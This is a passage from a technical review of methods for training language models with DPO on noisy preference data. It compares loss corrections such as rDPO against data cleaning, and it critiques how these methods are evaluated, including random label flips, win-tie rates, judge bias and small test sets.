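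Label errors can't be the main reason for rDPO's low scores either. rDPO trained on cleaned data still scored below DPO trained on uncleaned data on every dataset. Cleaning also helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO on three datasets, whereas it should have helped rDPO less if rDPO had already corrected for most of the wrong labels. Either rDPO's assumed flip rate ε didn't match the noise well, or the cleaning mostly removed bad prompts and poor responses, which correcting for flipped labels can't fix.

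When experimenters do tune each method, the ranking changes. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* describes a search for the best hyperparameters for every baseline, and rDPO finished well ahead of DPO on average in its experiments. The paper didn't test cleaned data, so a developer choosing between a tuned rDPO and a cleaned dataset has no good comparison to go by, unless the noise is random flips.

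Yeh and Li suggest that robust losses such as rDPO and KTO gain more from complex prompts than from the majority vote. The rDPO rewards don't support this, since the majority vote did better on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and complex prompts did better on the other two datasets.

### Newer tests of cleaning

A 2026 experiment in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* provides better evidence about swapping preference labels. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on several versions of HH-RLHF. For one version, an AI arbitrator checked the pairs that the paper's method had flagged, and the researchers deleted the confirmed errors. For another, they swapped the labels in pairs confirmed as reversed and deleted only the pairs with two faulty responses. They trained on each version for 1,254 steps, so training length can't explain differences in the results.

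The gains were small but look real. Cleaning raised accuracy on test preferences by up to about 0.6 percentage points, and the repaired version got 50 more test pairs right than the uncleaned one. In a second test, the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds per version. On the reversed pairs, every repaired run beat every uncleaned run, by 3.6% on average. So swapping can help, at least in how the model ranks responses, when it is limited to labels that a second check has confirmed as reversed.

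Confidence can also come from the labellers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) tests DPO on MultiPref, whose annotators recorded how sure they were. Filtering by their confidence raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7 to 45.2. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 36.1% but lowered the raw win rate from 39.5% to 38.7%. The paper's own method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is, scored higher on all three measures (46.6, 38.3% and 40.7%).

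More general signs of reliability seem to help very little. Li weighted comparisons in six preference datasets by more than ten signals, such as an annotator's English proficiency, likely fatigue or number of reviews. On four datasets the best signal barely changed the prediction loss, and on the other two it made predictions worse. These results measure how well a statistical model predicts preferences, not how well a language model writes, but they are a reason to be cautious about reweighting pairs by evidence unrelated to their content.

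### What random flips leave out

Tests that add uniform label flips favor loss corrections for three reasons. The noise has exactly the form the correction assumes. The experimenter knows the flip rate and can set ε to match it, as Luo and colleagues did for cDPO and rDPO. Swapping two responses at random also doesn't create bad prompts, ties or pairs of harmful responses, which are the cases where removing data has the clearest advantage.

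Corrections for flipped labels can perform much worse than plain DPO when no labels are flipped. In Luo and colleagues' simulated linear model with no flips, plain DPO had an error of 0.162, compared with 0.311 for the noisy likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. Both corrections assumed a positive flip rate and so exaggerated the strength of the preferences. An experiment whose lowest flip rate is 20% would not show this problem.

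Random flips also make the task easier for judges. They fall on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, and a reversed label on an obvious pair is easy to catch. They are independent of the judge's own mistakes, which real labelling errors often aren't. High accuracy at finding random flips is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find the errors people make.

Gao and colleagues' filter differs from the other methods in that random flips are the only kind of noise it couldn't reduce. The choice of noise alone can make a method look better or worse in a test, so it helps to see results for several kinds.

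### How much the scores can show

PrefCleanBench also reports a "win-tie rate", the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the response of the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as that of the model trained on uncleaned data. Models trained on data cleaned with GPT-4o's swaps scored between 51.5% and 62.5% on this measure, although their average reward fell on all four datasets. Two other reward models also scored them below the models trained on uncleaned data every time.

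Part of this conflict comes from counting ties as wins. If two equally good models tie on 20% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 60%, so a score above 50% needn't mean an improvement. With 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about seven points. GPT-4o both chose the swaps and judged the result, so its judgments may favour a model that has learned GPT-4o's preferences. Yeh and Li found high agreement between GPT-4o and people on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, but the model they checked was trained on data cleaned by the majority vote, so their result doesn't test for this bias.

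Average reward has a similar weakness, because the six reward models that selected pairs for removal and the seventh that scored the outcome can favour the same kinds of response. The ranking is fairly stable, though. Majority removal beat uncleaned data under all three scoring models on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, and under two of the three on UltraFeedback.

The size of an improvement depends heavily on the judge. *PLC-DPO* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rejudge some of the Qwen2.5-7B comparisons with plain DPO that a reward model had judged.

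| Test set | Method | Reward model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 80 prompts | PLC-DPO | 76.9% | 61.3% |
| Vicuna, 80 prompts | ROPO | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (200 prompts for Claude) | PLC-DPO | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (200 prompts for Claude) | ROPO | 58.9% | 56.5% |

Both methods still beat DPO, but on Vicuna their leads shrank by more than half. Results on small test sets are also noisy. In the same paper's experiment with added flips, ROPO's win rate on Vicuna rose from 55% to 65% as the flip rate went from 10% to 20%, and the extra flips are unlikely to have helped.

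None of these scores measures whether a method found the wrong labels. Some researchers address this by first choosing a set of labels to treat as correct. Pan and colleagues, for example, convert existing ratings into high and low labels, treat those as correct and then flip some of them, so any errors in the original ratings are also treated as correct. Yeh and Li instead propose a benchmark with partly verified labels, which would allow researchers to count both the errors a cleaning method catches and the correct labels it discards.
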